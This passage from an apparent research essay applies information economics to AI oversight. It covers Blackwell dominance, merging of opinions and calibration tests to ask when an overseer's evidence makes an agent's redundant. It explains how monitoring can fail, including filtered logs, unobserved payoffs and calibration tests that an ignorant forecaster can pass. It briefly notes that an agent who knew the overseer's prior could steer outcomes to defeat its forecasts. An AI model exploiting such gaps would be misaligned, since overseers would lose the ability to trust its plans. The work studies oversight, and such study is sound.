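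*Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World* (Börgers, 2023) shows that, with two states, one source is at least as good as another in every decision problem if it is at least as good in every simple bet, where a person acts if the probability passes some cut-off and otherwise declines. This explains why a few decision problems can fail to reveal a gain that is obvious in others. After a reading of "good", the agent's reading changes the overseer's decision only for cut-offs between 0.794 and 0.955. That range includes the risky action, with a cut-off of 0.85, but not the even bet, with a cut-off of 0.5. An overseer could therefore face thousands of even bets without finding a use for the agent's reading, and then badly need it for the first action with a large downside.

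The same gap can mislead an overseer who is scoring actions. After reading "good", the overseer scores the risky action at 1.00. If the agent's source reads "bad", the pooled estimate is −1.12. An agent that sees the score before choosing would still submit the action, because refusing scores 0.

Börgers distinguishes three things people might mean by calling P more informative than Q: P's outcome reveals Q's, P makes Q redundant, or P is better in Blackwell's sense. He asks whether redundancy can be recognised from each source's separate accuracy, and the four rows show that it can't. Recognising it requires testing both sources on the same cases and counting how often they err together. If the 90% and 70% figures are already known, and errors coincide equally often for good and bad plans, it is enough to count how often the sources agree, which doesn't require knowing which plans were good.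 They agree 75% of the time if the agent has a flipped copy and 66% if the errors are independent.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between the standalone and marginal value of an AI system's advice to a person. Standalone value is how much the AI's signal would improve a decision made with no other information. Marginal value is how much the signal adds to what the person already knows. The paper proves that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can be any number from zero upwards. The two instruments with independent errors give both extremes. For the even bet, the agent's source is worth 0.20 alone and adds nothing to the overseer's. For the risky action, it is worth nothing alone, because a probability of 0.7 is too low to justify acting, but it adds 0.38 whenever the overseer has read "good".

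An overseer who misjudges the correlation can do worse with the agent's reading than without it. Amin and colleagues study people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own evidence when the two overlap, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Suppose the agent has a flipped copy but the overseer assumes independent errors. If the overseer has read "good" and the agent's reading disagrees, the overseer's probability wrongly falls from 0.9 to 0.794, and they refuse a risky action that is really worth 1.00. This happens in a quarter of the cases where the overseer has read "good", so the average payoff in those cases is 0.75, compared with 1.00 if the overseer had ignored the agent.

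Amin and colleagues also model where overlap comes from by letting the person and the AI draw on a common pool of sources. If the AI's part of the pool is fixed, the share of its information that the person already has stays roughly the same as the AI becomes more capable. On this model, overlap depends on the subject and on which sources each of them can consult, so we would learn little about it from a capability test.

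### Two meanings of "more informed"

Brooks and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "more informed." The overseer's information may be more accurate than the agent's, which is Blackwell's ordering of experiments. Or the overseer may know everything the agent knows, which is refinement, an ordering of signals. A signal, unlike an experiment, includes how a source correlates with others. Refinement implies greater accuracy, but the example of the two instruments with independent errors shows that the converse is false.

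Green and Stokey (1978) proved a partial converse in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons*. If one experiment is better than another in Blackwell's sense, one can always build two signals with those accuracies such that the better one refines the other. For the 90% and 70% sources, the agent's reading can be a copy of the overseer's, flipped at random a quarter of the time. If the overseer sees both readings, they observe everything the agent observes, but their accuracy is still 90% because the flips carry no information about the plan.

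Green and Stokey offered the theorem as a shortcut for proofs. Partitions that refine each other are often easier to reason about than matrices of probabilities, so a researcher can prove a result for refinements and then apply it to every pair of sources that Blackwell's ordering ranks. This works for results that depend only on how accurate each source is, such as its value in a decision problem. Redundancy also depends on the correlation between the sources, so what holds for an overseer whose evidence refines the agent's doesn't carry over to every overseer who is merely more accurate. Green and Stokey's construction shows that a more accurate overseer *could* know everything the agent knows, but finding out whether the overseer does requires checking where the evidence came from.

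### Layers of overseers

In the bootstrapping proposal described earlier, each trusted agent helps to oversee the next, so several parties should each be better informed than those below them. Brooks and colleagues ask whether Green and Stokey's result extends to such hierarchies. Suppose we fix each party's accuracy, with each more accurate than those below it. Can we always arrange the evidence so that each party also knows everything that those below it know?

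For a chain, the answer is yes, because Green and Stokey's construction can be applied one step at a time from the bottom. The answer is also yes for a tree, but the construction sometimes has to add a party below a superior whose evidence has already been assigned. The new party then receives a noisy copy of the superior's evidence, and the superior and everyone further up also see that copy. The noise is independent of the state, so nobody's accuracy changes.

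The construction fails for a diamond, where two reviewers check the same assistant and report to the same chief. Brooks and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally likely states. The numbers below fit their argument. They show the probabilities each party might assign to the plan being good and, in brackets, how often each probability occurs.

| Party | Probability that the plan is good |
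|---|---|
| Chief | 0 (3/8), 1/2 (1/4), 1 (3/8) |
| First reviewer | 1/6 (1/2), 1/3 (1/8), 1 (3/8) |
| Second reviewer | 0 (3/8), 2/3 (1/8), 5/6 (1/2) |
| Assistant | 1/6 (1/2), 5/6 (1/2) |

Both reviewers are more accurate than the assistant, and the chief is more accurate than both reviewers. Suppose that everyone also knows what the people below them know, and consider the cases where the assistant's probability is 1/6. By iterated expectations, the first reviewer's probabilities in those cases must average 1/6. The first reviewer's probability is never below 1/6, so it must be exactly 1/6 in all of them. The chief must be certain that the plan is good whenever the first reviewer is. Each is certain of this in 3/8 of all cases, so they must be certain in the same cases. The chief is therefore never certain that the plan is good when the assistant's probability is 1/6.

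When the assistant is at 5/6, the second reviewer must be too, because the second reviewer never goes higher. So the second reviewer is at 2/3 only when the assistant is at 1/6. In those cases the chief's probabilities must average 2/3, and the only probability above 2/3 that the chief ever holds is 1. The chief must therefore sometimes be certain of a good plan when the assistant is at 1/6, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

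Brooks and colleagues prove a general rule about the graph that links each party to anyone directly above them. If there is never more than one route between any two parties, the graph is called a forest, and a suitable arrangement of the evidence exists whatever the accuracies are. Otherwise, there are some accuracies for which no such arrangement exists. The diamond is not a forest, because it has two routes from the chief to the assistant, one through each reviewer.

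The rule has an exception when there are only two states. Suppose two senior overseers each supervise the same two juniors, a shape that Brooks and colleagues call a crown. With three or more states, this arrangement can fail in the same way as the diamond. It always works with two, because for any two experiments there is then a least accurate experiment that is better than both. One can insert an imaginary tutor with this accuracy between the seniors and the juniors. Every route then runs through the tutor, which makes the graph a forest.

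The extension from refinement to redundancy is more important for oversight. Brooks and colleagues show that the same rule holds if we require only that the subordinates' evidence would not change the superiors' beliefs about the state, rather than that superiors know what their subordinates know. In the diamond, then, at least one of the four reporting lines must connect a superior to a subordinate whose evidence isn't redundant. With two states, the score of any action whose payoff differs between them determines the probability of each state, so a change in belief changes the score, and the central condition fails on that line too.

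These results hold everyone's accuracy fixed. If the chief receives all the reviewers' evidence, the chief becomes as accurate as that evidence allows, and no contradiction arises. But finding that accuracy rises with seniority does not by itself show that each senior party could vouch for the one below. The positive result for chains and trees is also limited. It helps someone who decides what each party sees, as a manager might within a company. Agents that gather their own evidence may make errors independent of their overseers', like those of the agent's separate instrument.

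The forest rule also limits what an outside auditor could conclude from watching a reviewer. An auditor who knows how the reviewer's probabilities are distributed after each combination of sources, but not how the sources work, can make two obvious checks. The reviewer's average probability should be the same for every combination, and adding a source should spread the probabilities out. With two sources, any reviewer who passes both checks could be reasoning correctly from some pair of signals. Brooks and colleagues show that with three or more sources, some patterns pass both checks even though no correct reasoner could produce them.

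### When the overseer has other sources

As the earlier coin example showed, a third source can make the agent's evidence no longer redundant, depending on how the third source's errors relate to those of the first two. Blackwell proved that if one experiment is better than another, it remains better when a person combines each of them with a third that is independent of both, given the state. So ten independent readings from the better experiment are better than ten from the worse one. Adding such an independent source also leaves redundant evidence redundant. For example, if the agent has a flipped copy of the overseer's reading, a report from someone with unrelated errors changes the overseer's probability, but the agent's reading still adds nothing.

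A third source whose errors depend on the agent's can reverse the comparison. Suppose again that the agent has a flipped copy of the overseer's reading, and that an inspector announces whether the agent's reading was right. Anyone who has the agent's reading then knows for certain whether the plan is good, but an overseer who has only their own reading is still unsure. The overseer's reading is right with probability 0.75 if the agent's was wrong, and 0.964 if the agent's was right. The 70% source, which was useless to the overseer before the announcement, is now more useful than the 90% one.

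The reveal-or-refine condition of Brooks and colleagues identifies the comparisons that no third source can reverse. It requires every reading the overseer might get to either settle the state or show what the agent saw. The overseer's 90% source never settles the state, because it can read "good" or "bad" for either kind of plan. To stay ahead whatever other sources turn up, this overseer must therefore see the agent's reading as well. Brooks and colleagues also found that weaker comparisons, including redundancy, become equivalent to the same condition when they have to hold whatever other sources are available. Real evidence about a complicated plan seldom rules out every possibility but one, so an overseer who wants redundancy to last as other sources are added will usually need to see nearly everything the agent sees.

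### When evidence arrives over time

So far each party has had a single reading, but an overseer may have to decide whether to approve a plan now or wait for another test. *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2026) describes a case, adapted from earlier work by Greenshtein, in which seeing the less accurate test first is better. In oversight terms, suppose a plan is good with probability 0.8, and the overseer prefers it to a safe alternative only if that probability is at least 10/11. Two tests with independent errors are available, one right 3/4 of the time and the other 2/3. The overseer sees the result of one test and can then choose at once or accept a small penalty to see the other.

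The overseer chooses the plan only if both tests are favourable, which raises the probability to 24/25. If the first test is unfavourable, the second can't change the decision, so the overseer takes the safe alternative immediately. If the first is favourable, it is worth waiting for the second. The final choice is the same in either order, but starting with the less accurate test reduces the expected loss from delay. That test comes out favourable 60% of the time, compared with 65% for the more accurate one, so the overseer waits for a second result less often.

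More accurate early evidence is therefore not always worth more, even when the total evidence ends up the same. Whitmeyer and Williams prove that one stream of evidence is at least as valuable as another, in every decision problem and alongside any other sources, exactly when it meets the reveal-or-refine condition in every period. If the condition fails in some period, the other stream can do better in a decision problem where only that period's action matters. In the two-test example, neither test reveals the state or the other test's result, so neither is a safe choice to have first in every problem.

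The condition must hold in every period, which is a strict requirement for an overseer who relies on logs of what the agent has seen. If complete logs arrive each evening, the condition holds in the evening. But an overseer who had to approve a plan that morning, without knowing for certain whether it was good, did not yet have whatever the agent had learned since the previous night.

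## Different starting beliefs and the theorem on merging of opinions

An overseer who receives complete logs has the same data as the agent, but the two can still draw different conclusions if they started from different beliefs. Christiano, whose mixed-prior formula shows what an agent maximises in that case, thought the choice of prior mattered little because data would settle it. In the example where the parties disagreed about what a site visit would show, there was only one visit, which was too little data to settle the disagreement. When the shared record is long, a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 supports his view.

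### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the overseer and the agent watch the same endless sequence of observations, such as whether each plan in a series succeeds or fails. Each starts with a prior over whole sequences and updates it on everything seen so far. Let dₙ be the largest gap, after n observations, between their probabilities for any future event, including events that depend on the entire future, such as "more than 60% of plans will succeed in the long run".

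The agent's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the overseer's if the agent gives probability zero to every event to which the overseer gives probability zero. This means the overseer rules out nothing that the agent thinks possible. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, dₙ then goes to zero with probability 1 under the agent's prior, so the agent is certain that the two will come to agree about all future events. For the overseer to be certain of this too, the agent must rule out nothing that the overseer thinks possible.

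*Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (Blackwell and Dubins, 1962) generalises an earlier result of Blackwell's about the digits of a random number. If the number has a probability density, once you have seen enough of its first digits, the remaining ones look uniformly random. So two people who assume different densities may disagree about the first digit but will agree about the later ones.

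### A success rate

The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for an unknown success rate. Starting from Beta(a, b) is like having already seen a successes and b failures, so after k successes in n trials the forecast for the next trial is (a + k)/(a + b + n). Suppose the overseer starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely, and the agent starts at Beta(10, 2), which puts most of its weight on high rates.

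| Shared record | Next trial succeeds (overseer) | Next trial succeeds (agent) | Long-run rate above 0.6 (overseer) | Long-run rate above 0.6 (agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 60 successes in 100 | 0.598 | 0.625 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 600 successes in 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The gap between the forecasts for the next trial falls from a third to 0.027 and then to 0.003. The parties take longer to agree about the long-run rate, and their probabilities still differ by more than 0.07 after 1,000 trials. In this example, the gap for the next trial shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the largest gap over the whole future shrinks as 1/√n.

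Christiano's remark holds up well here, at least for plans that depend on the next few trials. In his formula, the agent's beliefs matter only through its forecast of what the overseer will observe. Once that forecast nearly matches the overseer's own, the agent's expected score for a plan is close to the value the overseer would expect from it.

### Why the forecasts converge

The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* follows a single number, the ratio

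Zₙ = (agent's prior probability of the data so far) / (overseer's prior probability of the data so far).

The ratio starts at 1. In the Beta example, a success on the first trial moves it to 0.833/0.5 = 1.67, and a failure moves it to 0.167/0.5 = 0.33. The overseer thinks these are equally likely, so it expects the ratio after the trial to be 1, its current value. A quantity with this property at every step is a martingale, and a martingale that cannot go below zero converges. With 60 successes in 100 trials the ratio is 0.50, and with 600 in 1,000 it is 0.45. If the long-run success rate is 0.6, the ratio converges to 0.44.

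The ratio moves only when one party gave a higher probability than the other to what happened next. If it has almost stopped moving, and will stay put under nearly any continuation, the parties must be giving those continuations nearly the same probabilities. Writing Z∞ for the value at which the ratio settles, the exact relation is

dₙ = E_overseer[ |Z∞ − Zₙ| given the data so far ] / (2Zₙ).

The numerator is how much further the overseer expects the ratio to move. Absolute continuity makes dₙ shrink to zero on the sequences the agent expects. Without it, the ratio can fall towards zero on the sequences the overseer expects and grow without limit on those the agent expects, and the two may never agree.

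### Near and distant forecasts

Suppose the agent knows that the success rate is exactly 0.6, while the overseer still starts at Beta(1, 1). After 600 successes in 1,000 trials, both put the chance of another success at 0.600. But the overseer spreads their probability over a continuous range of rates, so they give probability zero to a long-run rate of exactly 0.6, which the agent considers certain. The QuantEcon lecture notes that dₙ stays at 1 forever in such cases, even though the forecasts for the next trial converge.

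Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, separated these two kinds of agreement. Strong merging, the Blackwell–Dubins kind, covers the entire future, while weak merging covers only events within some fixed number of periods. Kalai and Lehrer were studying how players in endlessly repeated games come to play an equilibrium. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, explains that weak merging was enough for them because players who discount future payoffs have no use for information about the infinitely distant future.

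Weak merging is also easier to check. Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky proved that if the forecasts for the next period converge, so do the forecasts for any fixed number of periods. Their *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996) loosens the requirement further with "almost weak merging", which allows periods in which the forecasts differ, as long as their share of all periods shrinks to zero. Almost weak merging can occur even without absolute continuity.

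The kind of merging an overseer needs depends on when the plan's results arrive. For example, a plan might require that a storage site never leak. The overseer thinks the chance of a leak in year m is 1/(m + 1), the agent thinks it is 1/(m + 1)², and both treat the years as independent. After a century without a leak, their forecasts for the next year differ by less than one percentage point, and the gap keeps shrinking. Yet the overseer is certain that the site will leak some day, while the agent puts the chance at about 1%, a disagreement the overseer would miss by comparing only yearly forecasts.

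### Priors that rule out each other's hypotheses

In an example from the QuantEcon lecture, one party thinks the success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and the other thinks it can't be above 0.5. If the second party is the overseer and the first is the agent, then after 600 successes in 1,000 trials the agent's forecast is 0.600 and the overseer's is 0.498. Further successes push the overseer's forecast closer to 0.5 but never past it.

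The overseer is initially certain that the two will merge, because the agent has ruled out nothing that the overseer considers possible. The agent gives merging only a 50% chance. If the true rate is below 0.5, dₙ goes to 0, and if it is above 0.5, dₙ goes to 1. An overseer's confidence that data will bring agreement is therefore weak evidence that it will, since a prior that excludes the truth can produce the same confidence.

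Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove that this either-or pattern is general. If two parties can update on the same evidence, each must be certain that they will end up either in consensus or polarised, even if absolute continuity fails. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, show that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging.

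If the hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, an overseer can avoid the problem by giving each of them some positive weight, and so rule out none of them. But no prior works for every possible process. For any prior, there is a process that always produces whichever outcome the overseer considers less likely, so the forecast is wrong by at least one half every time. An agent that knew the overseer's prior and controlled the outcomes could do this on purpose.

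Noguchi used conditioning rules to work out exactly which sets of processes a single prior can learn, in the sense of weak merging. A conditioning rule sorts all possible histories into a finite number of classes. It describes a process if histories in the same class give nearly the same odds for the next outcome. For example, a machine whose next result depends only on its last one needs two classes, "last trial succeeded" and "last trial failed". One prior can learn a set of processes exactly when some numbered list of these rules eventually describes every process in the set, to any desired accuracy. So a single prior can learn every process that depends only on a fixed number of recent outcomes, whatever that number is.

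Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. A prior can be absolutely continuous only relative to another prior, and in large spaces there is no single prior relative to which all others satisfy the condition. The condition also doesn't match the ordinary sense of two opinions being close. It fails if one party gives an event probability zero and the other gives it one in a million, but it can hold when their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that the theorem assumes a great deal of agreement already.

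That criticism seems right if the theorem is meant to explain how science reaches consensus. An overseer is in a somewhat better position, because they can sometimes choose their prior with a particular agent in mind. If the overseer knows the agent's prior and mixes it into their own with a weight of only 1%, absolute continuity holds. However, it is difficult to find out what the agent's prior is.

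### Private data

Suppose both parties have the same prior, which guarantees absolute continuity, but each sees only their own data. In world 4 of the Parkinson's example, the site is open and the waste is toxic. The team visits the site every day, the system tests the waste every day, and neither tells the other what it finds. The team's score for the laboratories stays at 4 from the first day, and the system's estimate stays at 2. The true payoff is −2, so both remain wrong indefinitely, by different amounts.

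The two parties have identical priors, so the lasting gap between their estimates comes from different evidence, and sharing one test result would close it. Someone who saw only the estimates might wrongly blame different starting beliefs and try to correct the team's prior. Merging requires the parties to condition on the same observations, so a longer record of site visits doesn't make up for a missing waste test. Aumann's theorem allows private data, but it applies only after the parties have exchanged estimates in some way.

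### Payoffs that nobody observes

Even when the parties see the same data and their priors exclude nothing, they can disagree forever about something the data never reveal. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Understanding the Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* gives an example. Charlie tosses a coin repeatedly and reports the results to Alice and Bob, who consider three hypotheses.

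| Hypothesis | Alice at the start | Bob at the start | Alice after many reports of heads | Bob after many reports of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, honest reports | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin always lands heads | 40% | 20% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Fair coin, but Charlie reports only heads | 20% | 40% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Alice and Bob both become sure that the next report will be heads, so their forecasts of the reports have merged. But the second and third hypotheses make the same predictions about reports, so no further report can change their relative odds.

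The same thing can happen with a waste monitor that has only logged "harmless". Either every batch is harmless, or half the batches are toxic and the monitor records only the harmless ones. Suppose the laboratories are worth 10 in the first case and −2 in the second, and the computers are worth 3 as before. Someone with Alice's final probabilities values the laboratories at 6 and chooses them, while someone with Bob's values them at 2 and chooses the computers. A thousand more log entries would not change either choice, because the monitor logs only "harmless" in both cases.

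Nielsen and Stewart's version of the theorem excludes this case by assuming that the evidence is complete, meaning that it eventually settles every event of interest. An overseer can't assume this, because often nobody measures the payoff.

The central condition does not detect this problem. If the agent has seen only the shared log, learning the agent's evidence would not change the overseer's score, so the condition holds by the overseer's own probabilities. An agent with Bob's beliefs will still submit the laboratories to an overseer with Alice's beliefs. This is the right choice according to the overseer's beliefs, and if half the waste is in fact toxic, the log will never reveal this. The overseer would learn more from a single unfiltered test that came back toxic than from any number of further log entries. When outcomes are hard to observe, measuring a few payoffs directly is likely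 to do more good than collecting more of the same data.

### How long merging takes

The theorem gives no date by which the parties will agree. Suppose a pump works on 90% of its runs, but it might wear out after exactly a million runs and then work on only 10%. The overseer gives wearing out a probability of 1%, and the agent gives it 99%, so neither has ruled out anything the other thinks possible. Under both hypotheses, each of the first million runs has a 90% chance of success. The parties therefore make identical forecasts for those runs, and the results don't help them learn which hypothesis is right. Their agreement during this period also gives the overseer no evidence that they will later disagree. For run 1,000,001, the overseer forecasts success with probability 0.892 and the agent with probability 0.108. If the pump has worn out, they will soon agree, since four failures in a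 row would raise the overseer's probability of wear to 98.5%.

Shared evidence can also make the parties disagree more for a while. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, one person gives an event G a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, and both consider a coin fair and unrelated to G. A "match" occurs if G happens and the coin lands heads, or if neither happens. Both people initially give a match a probability of 1/2. When they see the coin land heads, the first raises that probability to 0.9 and the second lowers it to 0.1. If an overseer and an agent give identical scores today, that is therefore only weak evidence that they would respond alike to tomorrow's data.

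Opinions can merge slowly even when the theorem applies. The QuantEcon lecture simulates two parties, one with a Beta(1, 8) prior and the other with a Beta(8, 1) prior, and draws the true rate from the first party's prior. After 2,000 shared observations, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event still averages 0.30. The slowest runs have true rates below 0.004, which the second party initially thought extremely unlikely.

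Although nobody can say in general when the disagreements will come, it is possible to limit how many there will be. Suppose the overseer has mixed the agent's prior into their own with weight w. The overseer's probability for any data is then at least w times the agent's, so the ratio Zₙ can never exceed 1/w and its logarithm can never exceed ln(1/w). The agent's expected value for that logarithm is a sum with one term for each period. Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much better the agent expects to forecast that period than the overseer. An inequality due to Pinsker adds that the squared gap between two forecasts is at most half their divergence. Putting these together, the number of periods in which the forecasts differ by more than g is, by the agent's expectation, at most

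ln(1/w) / (2g²).

With a weight of 1% and a gap of 0.1, the limit is about 230 periods. Nearly the same limit applies to the pump, where all the large gaps come after the millionth run. An overseer who can survive a couple of hundred bad forecasts can use this result even without knowing when they will occur. The result is much less useful if one bad forecast could be disastrous.

According to *The speed of rational learning* (1999), absolute continuity makes forecasts for the near future converge at a rate of 1/√t, except in a set of periods whose share of the total shrinks to zero. Conversely, convergence at the faster rate of 1/t implies absolute continuity. Neither result limits when the exceptional periods can occur.

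### Merging for computable reasoners

All these guarantees hold with probability 1 under somebody's prior, and the actual data could be among the exceptions. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) makes this point about the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which is usually read as a result only about a Bayesian's own beliefs. The paper also offers a game-theoretic version meant to connect forecasts with an idealised reality.

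*Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) uses Martin-Löf randomness to identify the sequences on which a form of weak merging happens when both priors are computable, meaning a program could calculate their probabilities to any accuracy. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a prior if it passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind that the prior implies it should pass. For a fair coin, for instance, about half the tosses in such a sequence must come up heads in the long run, and no program can predict them.

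Huttegger and colleagues consider an agent with a computable prior and every computable overseer who starts close enough to it that the agent's expected value for the logarithm of Zₙ never exceeds some finite bound, as in the mixing example. They prove that the divergences between the forecasts add up to a finite total for all of these overseers exactly when the data are Martin-Löf random for the agent's prior. If the data fail one of the tests, the total is infinite for at least one of these overseers. The same result holds for Schnorr randomness, a less demanding standard, if the limit of the expected logarithm must also be computable.

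The agent's confidence that opinions will merge is therefore only as reliable as its model of the data. An overseer can run statistical tests of that model, and if the data fail them, the overseer has a reason to stop relying on the agent's claim that opinions will converge. Passing any finite number of tests is weaker reassurance, since the theorem requires the sequence to pass them all.

Ray Solomonoff's universal mixture is a prior that comes close to ruling nothing out, because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. Solomonoff proved that its forecasts for the next observation converge, with probability 1, to those of any computable prior that generates the data. An overseer who used it would not have to guess the agent's prior, as long as that prior was computable. But no program can calculate the universal mixture exactly, and its forecasts fail to converge on some Martin-Löf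 random sequences. Huttegger and colleagues note that nobody has yet characterised exactly which sequences they do converge on.

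## Testing one forecaster's calibration against another's forecasts

An overseer who knows neither the agent's prior nor its evidence may still have a useful record of what each of them forecast for every past plan and how the plan turned out. Suppose for now that a plan pays 1 if it proves good and 0 if it doesn't, so that the overseer's score for a plan is the probability they give to the plan being good. If the agent's evidence is redundant for the payoff, the agent's forecasts should not help predict the overseer's errors, and a long record can show whether they do.

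### Calibration

Statisticians first used such records to test one forecaster at a time. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast 30%, on 60% of the days for which they forecast 60%, and so on. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), showed that people who obey the laws of probability, and who learn each outcome before making the next forecast, must expect to be calibrated in this sense and in a much broader one. Pick out days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew when forecasting. Let pₖ be the fraction of the selected days up to day k on which it rained, and πₖ the average forecast for those days. If the rule goes on selecting days for ever, then

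pₖ − πₖ → 0

with probability 1 under the forecaster's own prior. The rule might select days with forecasts near 30%, or only the days after rain. The second choice can expose a forecaster who treats the days as independent when rain in fact tends to follow rain. Such a forecaster may be calibrated over all days but will forecast too little rain for the days after a wet one.

The proof relies on the fact that, given what the forecaster knows, the outcome minus the forecast averages zero. The running total of these errors therefore behaves like winnings from fair bets. After k selected days the total is typically of order √k, so the average error shrinks to zero as k grows. The argument fails if the rule for selecting days can use their outcomes, because it could then select only the dry days.

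Dawid's theorem doesn't cover rules that select days by someone else's private forecasts, because the forecaster didn't know them. But the proof requires only that the errors average zero given whatever information the rule uses. If the agent's evidence is redundant for the payoff in every period, the overseer's errors still average zero given both the overseer's evidence and the agent's. The overseer should then be calibrated even on cases selected by the agent's forecasts, and anyone with the record can check this. Dawid's proof also covers quantities other than 0 and 1, as long as their variance is bounded, so the same check works for most payoffs.

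Forecasters can't judge their calibration by introspection alone and need to check their record. Suppose 80% of daily temperatures turn out higher than a forecaster's announced medians. An outsider would conclude that the medians were too low, but a forecaster who strictly obeys the laws of probability has to call it a coincidence, because they gave each temperature an even chance of exceeding its median. Dawid found this hard to accept, since no realistic forecaster is that sure of being calibrated. He recommended treating one's own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical system, and changing them when the record contradicts them. He conceded that this breaks the rules of coherent belief and may not improve the forecasts.

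### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated if it rains on half of all days, even if the rain follows an obvious pattern. Even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibration, whatever the weather does, if they are allowed to randomise their forecasts. Foster and Vohra prove this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by treating forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the sequence of outcomes.

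The forecaster must randomise. Oakes (1985) gave a strategy for Nature that defeats any deterministic forecasting rule. The strategy makes the true chance of rain depend on the forecast and always differ from it. For example, the chance could be 90% whenever the rule forecasts less than 50%, and 10% otherwise.

In one way of randomising, the forecaster announces multiples of 10% and keeps a tally of how often it has rained after each. It can't have rained less often than forecast after forecasts of 0%, or more often than forecast after forecasts of 100%. So unless some forecast's tally is exactly right, there must be two neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained more often than forecast after the lower one and less often than forecast after the higher one. The forecaster picks between these two at random. Rain makes the tally for 40% worse if they picked 40%, or the tally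 for 50% better if they picked 50%, and dry weather does the opposite. By choosing the odds to suit the size of the past errors, the forecaster can make these effects nearly cancel on average, whether or not it rains. Even an adversary who controlled the weather couldn't exploit the forecasts, because they would have to settle the weather before knowing which forecast would be picked.

Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that one forecaster can pass countably many calibration tests at once, including every test a computer program could carry out. Later results extended this to all tests that follow a single forecaster period by period and never fail someone who knows the true probabilities. An overseer can therefore be well calibrated while knowing nothing about the plans they are scoring.

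### Splitting the record by both forecasts

With two forecasters there is more to check. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed a cross-calibration test, which works as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into n equal intervals, with n greater than 4. In each period, both forecasters announce at the same time which interval contains their probability.
2. Sort the periods into groups, one for each pair of announced intervals.
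3. Compute how often the event happened in each group.
4. Pass a forecaster if, in every group that keeps recurring, this frequency ends up inside the interval that the forecaster announced.

Suppose one forecaster often puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% in the same months as another puts it at 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so at least one forecaster will fail the test. More generally, if each forecaster chooses from n intervals, there are only n² possible pairs. If the two keep announcing intervals that don't touch forever, at least one such pair must recur infinitely often. The frequency of the event over the periods with that pair can't settle inside both intervals, so the forecasters can't both pass. The ordinary test has only one forecaster, so there is no second forecast to conflict with the first, and a charlatan can exploit that.

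Feinberg and Stewart call someone who knows the true probability of the next outcome, given the outcomes so far, a true expert. They prove two main propositions about such experts and their rivals:

- A true expert passes with probability 1, whatever the other forecasters do.
- If a true expert is present, then for any strategy a false expert might use, the false expert fails with probability 1 on all but a "category one" set of true processes.

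The second proposition holds because a false expert can pass only by staying close to the true expert's forecasts in all but finitely many periods. Any fixed strategy does this only for a category one set of processes, which is small in a topological sense. Such a set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, each of which leaves gaps everywhere. This assurance is weaker than it sounds, because a category one set can still have probability 1. In an example from Feinberg and Stewart's paper, the sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated form a category one set, yet by Dawid's theorem that forecaster assigns the set probability 1.

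If no true expert is present, one false expert who knows the others' strategies can pass. If two false experts randomise independently, they can't both pass a slightly stricter version of the test, except on a category one set of outcome sequences. If they can coordinate their randomising, they can act as one forecaster and both pass.

### When the other forecaster has private evidence

By Feinberg and Stewart's definition, a true expert knows the probabilities given the public history, and no rival has private information about the next outcome. Rivals may study everyone's past forecasts and randomise their own, but nothing they know would improve on the true expert's forecast. This is the assumption that matters for oversight, because an overseer whose agent has private evidence may reason perfectly from everything they have seen and still fail the test.

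The overseer, using the 90% source, forecasts 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent, using the 70% source, forecasts 0.7 or 0.3. Both are calibrated when tested alone. The table splits the cases by both forecasts, first for an agent whose errors are independent of the overseer's, then for an agent that gets a copy of the overseer's reading that is sometimes flipped at random.

| Overseer's forecast | Agent's forecast | Share of cases (independent errors) | Fraction good (independent errors) | Share of cases (flipped copy) | Fraction good (flipped copy) |
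|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 33% | 0.955 | 37.5% | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 17% | 0.794 | 12.5% | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 17% | 0.206 | 12.5% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 33% | 0.045 | 37.5% | 0.10 |

When the errors are independent, 90% of the plans that the overseer scores at 0.9 are good overall, but the share is not 90% within either of the two groups defined by the agent's score, so the overseer is not cross-calibrated. The agent isn't either, because the fraction of good plans among those it scores at 0.7 is 0.955 or 0.206, depending on the overseer's score. In the flipped-copy case, only the overseer is cross-calibrated.

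An overseer who passes the ordinary test but fails the split one may still have reasoned well. The failure usually means that the agent's forecasts contain information the overseer lacks, which is what the overseer wants to find out. The result also depends on the width of the intervals. With five intervals, the overseer's forecast of 0.9 becomes "0.8 to 1", and the frequency of 0.794 falls outside that range by less than one percentage point.

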